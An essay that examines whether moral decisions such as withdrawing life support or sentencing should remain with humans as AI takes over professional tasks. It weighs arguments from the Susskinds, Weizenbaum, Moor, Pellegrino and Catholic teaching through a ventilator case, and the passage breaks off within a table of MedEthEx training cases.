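# Whether moral decisions in medicine and other work should stay with humans as AI takes on more tasks

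## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the work of doctors, lawyers and other professionals. One common view is that AI will end up with most of the tasks while people keep the moral decisions, such as whether to withdraw life support from a patient or how to sentence an offender. A moral decision here means a choice that depends on what we owe to people or on which values should take priority, and that facts alone do not settle. For example, whether a patient's kidneys will recover is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, but the answer would not settle whether another three months on life support would be worth it to her.

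Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A job is a bundle of tasks.
2. AI will take over more and more of those tasks.
3. Some of the tasks are moral decisions.
4. Moral decisions ought to stay with humans.
5. Professionals will therefore keep a moral role, whatever else they lose.

The claims about jobs as bundles of tasks and about AI taking over tasks are economic, and can be checked against what happens in workplaces. The claim that moral decisions ought to stay with humans is ethical, and labour statistics cannot prove it. The conclusion is a forecast, which follows only if people do what they ought to do and if the moral part of a job can be separated from the rest.

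### From the Susskinds' question to the economics of jobs

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, gave the argument much of its recent form. Oxford Martin School's *The future of the professions* (2015), the notice for a talk they gave that November, included the question of which tasks to reserve exclusively for people. Susskind and Susskind (2018) treated the subject more fully in *The Future of the Professions*, a paper they had read to the American Philosophical Society the year before. They wrote that professionals tend to think of their work as one indivisible lump, when in daily practice it consists of many different tasks, some of which need a traditional professional while others need a different sort of worker or no worker at all.

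The Susskinds also attacked the argument, common among professionals, that machines cannot take over their work because it requires judgement, which machines lack. They called the mistake behind it the "AI Fallacy", the belief that a system can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. They admitted to having made this mistake themselves. In the 1980s they thought that no computer could beat a chess champion, because champions cannot explain how they choose their moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 330 million moves a second. A Stanford system matched leading dermatologists at spotting cancerous lesions by comparing a photograph with 129,450 past cases, without using a doctor's judgement.

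If the Susskinds are right, the limits of what machines can do are a poor basis for reserving tasks for humans, and a lasting basis has to be moral. They therefore asked whether there are tasks that machines ought not to perform even if they can. American courts already used software to assist with parole decisions, and the Susskinds asked whether we would be comfortable with a similar system passing life sentences. Some systems could rival leading physicians at diagnosis, and they asked whether we would be comfortable with one deciding to turn off a life-support machine. They left both questions open and called for public debate.

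Richard Susskind has since told the Jewish Telegraph that he would not want a machine to make either decision. His reasons are less clear, because in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018) he had argued that clients want the results professionals bring, not the professionals themselves: patients want health, and litigants want a fair and final end to their dispute. He allowed that some ways of working might be valuable for their own sake, but said he struggled to find examples. His positions are consistent if he worries that a machine at the bedside would make people uneasy or decide badly, but hard to reconcile if he thinks a person ought to decide whatever the results.

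His essay also challenges the argument's starting point. He thought professionals were wrong to take comfort in listing the tasks that machines cannot do, because a new way of reaching the same result may make the task unnecessary. For example, no robot can deliver a closing speech to a judge, but an online court doesn't need one because the parties submit their arguments electronically. Moral decisions could become unnecessary in the same way. A drug that reliably repaired injured brains would spare families and doctors many decisions about life support without handing those decisions to a machine.

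In a reply to the Susskinds, Delacroix thought their account of the professions left too much out. Clients are vulnerable when they come to lawyers, and in her view the responsibility this creates is a reason to oppose wholesale automation and to favour systems that help professionals meet that responsibility.

The evidence that AI is taking on more tasks has become much stronger since the Susskinds wrote. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on everyday tasks from 44 occupations, drawn from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), graders in blind comparisons on 220 tasks judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. However, these comparisons cover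 only finished pieces of work, and a model's ability to draft an excellent report on a case does not by itself give anyone a reason to let it decide the case.

Economists have begun to model whether a job is then split up. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) imagined a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either assist or perform alone. If the tasks are easy to split, AI takes one and the human's job narrows to the other, but if they can't be reassigned separately, the human keeps both and AI improves the work. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk on this research, gives radiology as an example of such a "strong bundle". It notes that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and that the specialty is hiring at record levels despite a famous warning in 2016 that AI would displace it. AI can also regroup tasks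 without fully automating any of them, by making it easier to coordinate work or pass on its context, although *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence from real projects remains limited.

The difference between weak and strong bundles matters a great deal for moral decisions. In a weak bundle, a doctor might keep little except the moral decisions, and come in at the end to settle cases that machines have examined and described. In a strong one, she also keeps the examinations and conversations from which she learns what is at stake. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. A hospital that followed this pattern would keep its senior consultants but lose the junior posts in which doctors learn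 to make moral decisions.

### Daniel Susskind's three limits

Daniel Susskind later considered the extreme case, asking what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He found three limits to automation.

One is comparative advantage. He imagines that Lionel Messi, the world's best footballer, is also its fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because an hour of knitting would take him away from far more valuable work than it would any other knitter. In the same way, it can make sense to give machines the tasks where their lead matters most and leave people the rest, since idle workers are a waste. As Daniel Susskind stresses, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. It also doesn't imply that people would keep the moral tasks, and they might be left folding laundry instead.

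People's preference for other people is another limit on what AI takes over. Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess for decades, yet the game is more popular than ever because people like to watch people play. A dying patient may likewise want the company of someone who can feel what she is going through, not just a system that recognises her distress. But tastes change, and he doubts that patients would insist on a human doctor however good the alternative became.

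The moral limit concerns tasks that people believe a human *ought* to perform, whether or not anyone would enjoy the human version more. Some appeal to a human capacity for moral judgement, others to accountability or to solidarity between the person who judges and the person judged. Daniel Susskind counts aligning AI with human values among these tasks.

He argues that how long the moral limit lasts depends on the kind of reason behind it. An outcome-based reason for a human to decide lapses if humans do not decide better, while a process-based reason holds however good the results of a machine's decision would be. The two are easy to confuse. The claim that a human must decide because a human can explain the decision sounds like a principle, but it depends on humans explaining better than machines. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis will start with the textbook and, if pressed, fall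 back on instinct and experience, and a machine may one day give the clearer account. If explanation is the reason for having a human decide, the machine should then decide instead.

He therefore tests a moral limit by whether it rests even partly on outcomes. If it does, it no longer holds once machines do well enough, so only a limit based purely on process survives. He adds that as results improve, even people who defend purely process-based limits will find it harder to keep their convictions.

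To state the test in algebra, let *h* be how good the results are when a person decides, *m* how good they are when a machine decides, and *v* the extra worth of having a person decide. The purist refuses to weigh these against each other, but someone who lets results count will keep the human as long as the machine's lead, *m* − *h*, is smaller than *v*. If *m* can rise without limit while *h* and *v* stay fixed, that lead can eventually exceed *v*.

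Writing the test this way also shows that it assumes the machine's lead can grow large. But some decisions have a limit on how good the result can be. Where careful people already come close to that limit, the machine's lead must stay small, and even a modest *v* is enough to keep the decision with a human. For such decisions, a mixed view may last longer than Daniel Susskind allows.

### A patient on a ventilator

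In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man is unconscious and on a ventilator in intensive care, ten days after his heart stopped at home and paramedics restarted it. He left no written instructions. His doctors want to talk to his daughter about withdrawing treatment, which *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* defines as ending a therapy without replacing it with an equivalent, while fully expecting the patient to die.

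His lack of instructions is common. Of the 73 patients in *Withholding and withdrawal of care in the ICU of Eastern France*, only nine had written advance directives, and the medical team opened the discussion in 65 cases.

The decision to turn off a patient's ventilator has five parts. Someone has to estimate what will happen to the patient, list the options, find out what the patient would want, weigh all of this, and authorise a course of action and answer for it. AI has advanced further on some of these parts than on others.

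AI has made the most progress in *prognosis*. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review of the field, reports that machine-learning models can improve on the standard scores for predicting death in intensive care. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of machine learning for brain computed tomography*, reviewed systems that read brain scans to predict neurological outcome after cardiac arrest, which is this man's situation. But Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that when doctors judge a case hopeless and withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the death then looks like proof that the case was hopeless. A system that learns from such records may repeat the error on a larger scale.

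Software that supports diagnosis and treatment can help with *listing the options*. For this patient, the doctors could continue treatment, continue it for a limited trial period, or withdraw it. But the options depend on law and custom as well as medicine, and in some countries withdrawal would not be one of them.

*Finding out what he would want* falls to his daughter. She is his surrogate, a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them, and she must choose as he would have chosen. Research cited by Prince and colleagues found that surrogates misjudge the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that many find the task very stressful. Some ethicists have proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and records to predict his choice. The tool is still hypothetical,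 and Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the records contain real evidence of his wishes, people can read it themselves, and if they do not, the model will produce a plausible guess.

Software already exists for *weighing*, which looks like the most human part. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, gave 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam 25 invented cases each and asked them whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. They used the answers to build a statistical model that gives each option a score, adjusts the score for each feature of the case, and converts the scores into the share of doctors who would choose each option. In one example, the screen shows that 9% would continue life support.

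The weights can be inspected. If the patient or family would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable, the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it fall to about one twenty-seventh of what they were. Each step up in age (the cases used 40, 55, 70 and 85) cuts those odds to less than a sixth. Between 40 and 85, age therefore counts for more than the patient's values.

Someone has to decide whether that is right, and the model cannot help. Thoral and colleagues say that it cannot explain why a criterion matters and that it may reinforce majority opinion. They also cite similar experiments in which members of the public were more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw treatment, so a model built from the public's answers would give different advice. Better prognosis would not settle the question either. A system might establish that this man has a 2% chance of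 waking, but Prince and colleagues say that machine learning cannot determine how small a chance is too small.

Moral competence is the capacity to give acceptable moral answers by recognising and weighing the relevant considerations. The Amsterdam model may give acceptable answers, but it does so because 36 doctors weighed the considerations. Moral deference means accepting another person's moral verdict on their word, without seeing for oneself why it is right. A doctor who reads "9%" on the screen and stops thinking has deferred to the colleagues who did the weighing.

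The remaining task is *authorising the choice and answering for it*. Connecting software to a ventilator is not technically difficult, but a family can demand an account of an order to stop ventilation. Prince and colleagues hold that doctors or courts must retain final responsibility for life-and-death decisions, with AI as an aid. Their view relies on the idea of a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. If software that is not a moral agent causes a wrongful death, and no doctor, manager or developer can fairly be blamed, there is a responsibility gap.

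### Three senses of "only humans decide"

The claim that only humans decide such things may be about *ability* (only humans can), *authority* (only humans have permission to), or *practice* (only humans in fact do). In the ventilator case, one of these can easily be true while another is false. A system might weigh the considerations better than any doctor on the ward but have no permission to act. Or the hospital might require a doctor's approval for every withdrawal, which leaves authority with a human, while the software decides in practice because the doctor on duty approves whatever it ranks highest.

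In an arrangement called a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, what a system proposes before it takes effect. This gives the person authority over the decision but does not ensure that they exercise judgement in practice, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Prince and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that doctors may be tempted to leave decisions to AI and withhold their own judgement.

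The argument about the professions mixes these senses. The Susskinds' AI Fallacy is a warning against confident claims about ability. The claim that moral decisions ought to stay with humans is about authority, and one can accept it while granting that a machine would decide just as well. But the conclusion that professionals will keep a moral role is about practice, and a rule that they must sign off on decisions is not enough to establish it. A hospital that wanted to know whether its doctors still made the decisions would have to find out whether they ever disagree with the software and what they do when that happens.

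## The case for keeping moral decisions human on principle

Some people hold that a human should decide whether to withdraw life support, or how long to imprison someone, even if a machine would decide better. Their reasons concern how the decision is made rather than how good the result is, so evidence of better machines does not refute them. But the better machines are at making these decisions, the more people give up by leaving them to a human.

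Suppose that 1,000 patients each face a decision about their treatment, and that 120 would reject the decision on reflection if doctors made it, compared with 60 if a machine did. Keeping these decisions with doctors on principle would then leave 60 more patients with a decision they would reject.

That 60 is the difference between two totals, and switching to the machine may affect more than 60 people. If the machine fails only patients whom the doctors would also have failed, switching helps 60 people and hurts nobody. If the machine and the doctors fail entirely different people, switching helps 120 and hurts 60. A patient who doesn't know which group she will fall into faces a simpler choice, because having a human decide raises her risk of a bad decision from 6% to 12%.

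The gap would grow to 120 if the machine improved until it failed nobody, and it could also widen if doctors got worse, for example through lack of practice. By Daniel Susskind's test, anyone who would hand over the decision at some wider gap is already letting results count.

### Weizenbaum on tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, whatever their abilities. He came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

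He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The longer extract that Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, reproduces goes on to a different argument:

1. Some tasks demand wisdom.
2. We do not now have any way of making computers wise.
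3. We therefore ought not now to give computers those tasks.

The word "now" makes this claim weaker than it first appears, because it depends on computers lacking wisdom and would no longer apply if someone built a wise one. Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable bases would still apply then, and he needed a separate defence for it.

Weizenbaum (1976) wrote *A Response to John McCarthy* in reply to a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. He said he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence must remain alien to ours across a certain range of human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike ours. On this view, however well a machine reasons, it lacks experience that matters in the ventilator case, because it has never been ill or feared for a parent.

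Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that Weizenbaum's argument confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may be an outsider to a community and still make better medical decisions than anyone in it. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never explained what he meant by "bases". If he meant the justifications a computer can offer, people can inspect and judge those on their merits. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

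Moor is right that a machine's justifications are not necessarily unacceptable. If a system gives a judge a good reason for a shorter sentence, the reason is no worse for coming from a machine. Moor concluded that we should ask which decision-maker better serves our goals, and that saving lives could be a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide.

His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. He thought this would hardly restrict computers, since people rarely change their basic goals. In medicine it could restrict them a great deal, because families and doctors often have to decide whether a longer life matters more than a less painful one.

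Another of Weizenbaum's arguments does not depend on the quality of a machine's reasons. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much harm to human culture.

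Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN, tried to turn the book's theme into an explicit argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set it out, it runs:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
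3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan objected that we sometimes want impersonal treatment. An election is fair partly because every vote counts the same, no matter who cast it. He also warned that, taken to an extreme, the argument would mean preferring the worst human decision-makers to the best programs.

Weizenbaum accepted that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but thought the surgeon should still see the patient as a whole person. This suggests that a doctor may apply an impersonal rule as long as she does not lose sight of the person. The reasoning works for medicine but not for voting, where nobody needs to see the voter as a whole person and nobody feels degraded by impersonal treatment. The argument for keeping moral decisions human seems sound only for decisions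 that depend on the particulars of someone's life, such as whether a patient would want three more months on a ventilator.

If Weizenbaum was right about the basis of decisions, the invented example undercounts the machine's failures. On reflection, patients would reject its verdicts because of how it reached them, even when they liked what it decided, so it would fail nearly all 1,000. But that is a prediction about patients, and some of them would surely take the lower risk. Improving the machine does less to answer his worry about culture, since a better machine would attract more users and spread the damaging self-image faster. That worry would weaken if people lived with such machines for a generation and thought no less of themselves. It therefore applies however good the individual verdicts are, but it depends on a forecast about society that could turn out false.

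### A person judged by a person

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, locates what would be lost in the relationship between the person who judges and the person judged. He argues that when one human being stands in judgement over another, there is a solidarity between them, because both have a rational nature and the opportunity to exercise it. As an argument for keeping such decisions human, this becomes:

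1. A human judge and the person judged share a rational nature that both can exercise.
2. This gives their encounter a value that does not depend on whether the verdict is correct.
3. A machine does not share that nature.
4. Something of value therefore disappears when a machine does the judging, even if it reaches the same verdict.

The argument suits a criminal court better than it suits the man on the ventilator. A defendant can address the judge, who may be moved or ashamed, and each can imagine being in the other's place. The man on the ventilator is unconscious, cannot exercise his rational nature and will never know who decided. His daughter can talk with the doctors as one person to another, but then the solidarity is between them and her, not with the man whose life is at stake.

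Institutions already make many decisions by rule or committee, without any such encounter. A driver caught by a speed camera pays a fixed penalty, and a panel that has never met a patient may refuse to fund her drug. A defender of human decision-making can fairly reply that people wrote the rules, live under them and will hear an appeal. But a machine that applied rules written by people, with an appeal to a person, would meet the same conditions. The reply is therefore only an argument against letting the machine make the final decision.

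A patient might also say that she would rather have a better decision than a human one. If we owe her solidarity, she may be free to waive it, just as she may decline to hear her prognosis. A defendant has less freedom to waive it, because a court judges on behalf of the public, and other citizens have an interest in how it treats offenders. The argument is therefore stronger for sentencing than for medicine, although the example of the 1,000 patients is harder to apply to a court, because many offenders would reject a just sentence even on reflection.

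Under this argument, the 60 patients would know that a fellow human being had judged them, even if badly. Some would value that and others would find it no consolation. Since solidarity is one good among several, someone who believes in it can consistently let AI decide when its judgment is sufficiently better than a human's.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, wanted an objection that would not disappear as the weapons improved. One of their arguments concerns the reasons behind an act:

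1. In grave matters such as killing, it is morally important that whoever acts does so for the right reasons.
2. A machine may select the option that the right reasons favour, but it does not select it for those reasons.
3. Handing such an act to a machine is therefore morally objectionable, even if the machine chooses as a conscientious person would have.

Some who would keep moral decisions human compare the machine with a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He may obey every law of war and kill only people whom a better soldier would also have killed, yet something is still wrong with sending him. The equivalent in a hospital would be a doctor who withdraws treatment because she wants the bed. If the patient would have refused further treatment, as he might well have, her decision is right, but she did not make it for his sake.

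The argument's main weakness is that humans often decide for bad reasons. If 200 of the doctors' 880 acceptable verdicts in the invented example came from doctors thinking mainly about beds, the doctors reached 680 acceptable verdicts for the right reasons. The machine reached 940, but none for any reason in the required sense.

The argument from motives supports people over machines only to the extent that those people are conscientious. A proponent can say that doctors can improve their motives and a machine has none to improve, but that does not show that a bad motive is better than no motive. Many defendants would prefer a machine that felt nothing to a judge who despised them.

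Hospital protocols are also a problem for the argument. A doctor may follow one without thinking about the particular patient's good, and few people consider that a grave wrong. One answer is that the people who wrote the protocol had good reasons. But managers who install a machine because it will spare 60 patients a bad verdict also have a good reason.

The argument has an uncomfortable implication for the 60. Good reasons are to a doctor's credit, but the patient has to live or die with her decision. The premises show that right reasons count for something, but not that they outweigh everything else. A person could therefore accept all of the premises and still choose the machine, whether at a gap of 60 or at a wider one. If the patient had asked for the better decision, that would be another reason to choose the machine.

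### The doctor's promise

Edmund Pellegrino, an American doctor and philosopher, argued that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that its duties come from its own purpose, the good of the sick person. In his view, illness harms a patient's freedom and sense of self as well as her body, and makes her depend on someone with more knowledge. In response, the doctor makes what Pellegrino called an "act of profession", a public promise to use that knowledge for her good.

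Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, apply this account to AI. They take from Pellegrino three questions that a doctor must answer in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. Their case that it cannot settle the third runs roughly as follows:

1. What should be done depends on this patient's values and circumstances as well as on the evidence.
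2. Joining these takes practical wisdom, exercised by someone who has promised to serve the patient and can respond to her suffering.
3. AI cannot make that promise, respond in that way or exercise that wisdom.
4. The judgement about what should be done must therefore remain with a clinician.

One objection is that clinicians err too. They get tired, fix on their first impression and stop looking too early, so patients might lose little if clinicians deferred to an accurate system. Omeljančiuk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that the same weaknesses tend to make clinicians rely too much on the system. They add that clinicians who work with biased recommendations can pick up the bias and repeat it later without the system.

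This answer is weaker than it looks. It shows that a doctor working with AI makes errors of her own, but that could just as well be a reason to remove the doctor. It also depends on results, so it isn't a process-based reason.

A further difficulty is that Pellegrino starts from the patient's good as the purpose of medicine. If a machine serves that good better, the internal morality of medicine seems to favour the machine. Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish accuracy from rightness, since a correct prediction does not establish what should be done for a particular person. But the hypothetical machine is also better at choosing what is right, at least as patients themselves would judge on reflection.

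Anyone who defends keeping moral decisions human on principle has to say that a doctor's care is itself part of the patient's good. Wagner (2026) makes a case of this kind in *Why care resists coding*. He describes care as responding to a patient's changing needs, attending to her as a particular person, and being answerable for how one has understood and met those needs. In his example, a patient who has gone home receives automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs, but nobody is there to notice what she leaves out.

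Wagner reports research in which people found a human touch more comforting than a robot's even when the physical sensation was identical, which suggests that the worth of an act can depend on who performs it. Another experiment randomly assigned patients to scenarios with a doctor, AI supervised by a doctor, or AI alone. Those in the AI-only group reported less trust and satisfaction and were less willing to seek such care in future. But these findings describe what people feel and prefer, which can change, and they would not hold for a patient who preferred the machine.

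Wagner also worries about that change. He argues that if hospitals routinely substitute machines for carers, people may come to expect no more from care than correct procedure. Weizenbaum's fear about self-image was similar. In both cases, each patient might be content with the substitution while a standard that everyone relied on slowly fell. This is a good reason not to let one patient's consent settle the question, although it again relies on a forecast.

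Where a tool demonstrably reduces error, Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails in her professional responsibility. They add that she has a duty to consult the tool but never a duty to defer to it. On their view, a wider gap between the tool's performance and the clinician's makes consultation more urgent but does not transfer the decision. Consultation may reduce the 60 extra bad verdicts that result from keeping doctors in charge. If it cut the doctors' failures from 120 to 80, there would be 20 extra bad verdicts instead. Those 20 people could still ask what the doctor's promise was worth to them, and the only answer is that they were cared for by someone bound to them by it.

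### The religious position

The Catholic Church states the prohibition without any threshold. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, treats human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body and relationships, whom God created to seek truth and goodness. For decisions about treatment, its reasoning comes to this:

1. Decisions about a patient's treatment carry moral responsibility and must respect the patient's dignity.
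2. Of humans and machines, only humans are moral agents.
3. Such decisions must therefore always remain with people, who should never delegate them to AI.

Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in October 2025, when he told Latin American doctors that AI could greatly help clinical care but could never take the doctor's place.

Much of this argument does not require religious belief. Many secular philosophers share the premise about moral agents, which a later section examines. Faith adds a reason to treat dignity as something that nobody can give up, including the patient. Her preference for the machine therefore does not settle whether it should make the decision.

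An opponent can reply that a bad verdict also offends dignity, and that having doctors decide produces twice as many. The Catholic answer to such arguments is that we may not do wrong to prevent a larger number of bad outcomes. That answer applies here only if letting a machine decide is wrong in itself, which is the point in dispute. Doctors sometimes decide from bad motives, but this is a weak objection to keeping moral decisions human, since on this view doctors are responsible for their motives. Their use of rules is also a weak objection. Catholic hospitals in the United States follow written directives from their bishops, but a person has to apply them.

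This position is the least likely of these to change if the gap widens. A Catholic who accepts the note can grieve for the 60, or for 120, and want doctors to use every tool that would reduce the number, without concluding that a machine should decide.

### Advice from a machine

Most of these arguments permit AI advice. *Antiqua et Nova* welcomes AI as an aid to diagnosis, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that doctors should sometimes be required to consult it. Tasioulas's argument from solidarity allows a judge to hear AI advice as long as the judge still makes the judgment. Wagner argues that using AI to support clinicians can be ethically defensible if a human remains answerable for interpreting the patient's needs.

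Advice on the moral question itself calls for more caution. Omeljančiuk and colleagues allow that an ethically trained system could strengthen the moral reasoning of a clinician who thinks critically. Yet they avoided basing their account on a list of ethical principles, partly because someone could code such a list into software that might then overrule the clinician's ethical judgement. Advice can also weaken a clinician's judgement even when it only repeats what she already thought. In research they cite, clinicians tended to accept AI's agreement with their first assessment uncritically. The resulting errors affected an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and showing the clinicians the system's reasoning did not meaningfully help.

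Under the right-reasons argument, a doctor may let an AI system point out moral considerations, but she should not follow its bare verdict, even if she signs the order herself. If the system reminds her that the patient once refused a similar treatment for his wife, she can see why that matters and act on it. If it tells her only that withdrawing treatment is the right choice, and she complies, that is moral deference, because she acts on the system's recommendation rather than on the reasons that make withdrawal right.

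Weizenbaum comes closest to ruling out advice altogether. He opposed machine psychotherapy even though a machine therapist makes no decision about anyone's life support or prison sentence. In 1972, in a passage that Berry quotes, he warned that nobody is responsible any longer for "what the machine says" and that people have no basis for challenging it. He was also skeptical of human moral experts, and told McCarthy that he did not believe people needed expert guidance on moral questions. If the man's daughter asked a chatbot whether to let her father die, the decision would still be hers, but Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy would apply to the conversation.

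## The case for giving AI a part in moral decisions

People who want AI to take part in moral decisions disagree about how large its part should be. Some would let it decide wherever it decides better than people do. Others would leave every decision with a person and use AI as an adviser on the moral question itself. Both groups doubt how well people decide without help.

### How much depends on who decides

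In 1995 Deborah Cook and colleagues published a survey of 1,361 doctors and nurses in Canadian intensive care units. Each respondent read 12 patient descriptions and chose a level of care for each, from comfort measures alone to full intensive care. More than half chose the same level in only one of the 12 cases. In eight cases, more than 10% chose opposite extremes.

Everyone read the same descriptions, so the differences came from the respondents, not the patients. They were answering questions about written cases, though, and in practice colleagues and relatives talk to each other, which may bring their views closer. Disagreement also doesn't prove that anyone was wrong, since more than one choice may be acceptable. But it is hard to defend a system in which a patient's survival depends on which doctor is on duty.

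*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes how people fall short of their own moral standards. People miss relevant information or have no time to process it. They fail to apply principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort a committed egalitarian's judgement. Even when they judge well, weakness of will or low blood sugar can stop them acting on that judgement.

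One of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples is less convincing. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while nobody imposed them for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death. They treat this as an inconsistency driven by fear of sudden and unfamiliar disasters. But malaria spreads through mosquitoes and HIV does not spread through casual contact, so an official could consistently treat them differently from plague. To treat like cases alike, someone first has to judge which cases are alike.

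A program can also be consistent and wrong, as it would be if it withdrew ventilation from every patient over 80. So although variation among doctors is a good reason to look for help with these decisions, it does not show that a machine would make better ones.

### Moor's conditions for letting a computer decide

Moor thought people should test whether a computer can make a decision well. In 1979 he criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics for answering this empirical question before the evidence was in. Whether to give a computer the authority to make the decision depends on the consequences of doing so.

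How to test decision-making ability depends on the type of decision. Moor's example of a decision under "clear standards" is a bet on a horse, which either wins or doesn't. If someone keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that they can't explain how. Under "fuzzy standards", people struggle to classify decisions as correct or incorrect, so they have to examine the reasons for each decision. For example, a colleague can't count how many of a professor's grades are correct but can check her justification for each one.

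The decision about the man on the ventilator falls under fuzzy standards, so a team following Moor would need more than a record of accurate prognoses before handing it to an AI system. They might collect the reasons the system gave in several hundred past cases, mix them with doctors' reasons, and ask experienced clinicians to judge them without knowing whose they were. If the clinicians judged the system's reasons clearly better, Moor would see a strong case for letting it decide.

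Moor rejected three rules that would have limited which decisions computers could make. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. He thought following this rule in medicine could lead to too many deaths. Another was that computers should never make decisions that people make better. Moor thought it might be right to accept slightly worse decisions if this spared people dangerous or very tedious work, such as prolonged space travel.

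He even rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, he argued, we should not let people intervene. This reasoning is harder to apply to life support. We can count crashes, so we could learn that overriding the computer made things worse, but nobody has a comparable count of patients whose treatment doctors wrongly withdrew. Without one, a hospital could not show that its doctors' overrides did more harm than good.

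Moor thought people would remain responsible for decisions they delegated to computers. Since nobody can sue a computer, people must keep asking what it is competent to do, how anyone has demonstrated this, and why using it serves their values better than using a person. He worried that economic pressure would stop them asking. In one of his examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

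Moor would bar computers only from deciding our basic goals and values or the priorities among them, but this rule may be impossible to keep. *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a reply to his paper, argues that values are intertwined with computer decision-making. For example, in the Amsterdam model of life-support choices, age counts for more than the patient's values, although nobody deliberately chose that priority.

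### A rule learned from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to build programs that could work out what is right. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two of them.

The first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is, at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. Suppose an action has a 0.8 chance of pleasing each of two people somewhat (1) and a 0.5 chance of greatly displeasing a third (−2). It scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6. The Andersons moved on from this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five.

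Their medical program, MedEthEx, deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores each option by how far it satisfies or violates three duties that can conflict: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from things like pain or irrational fear.

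The program learned from four cases. In each cell below, the first score is for accepting the refusal and the second is for trying again.

| Refusal | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-held religious grounds | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 | +2 / −1 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Accept |
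| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | Try again |

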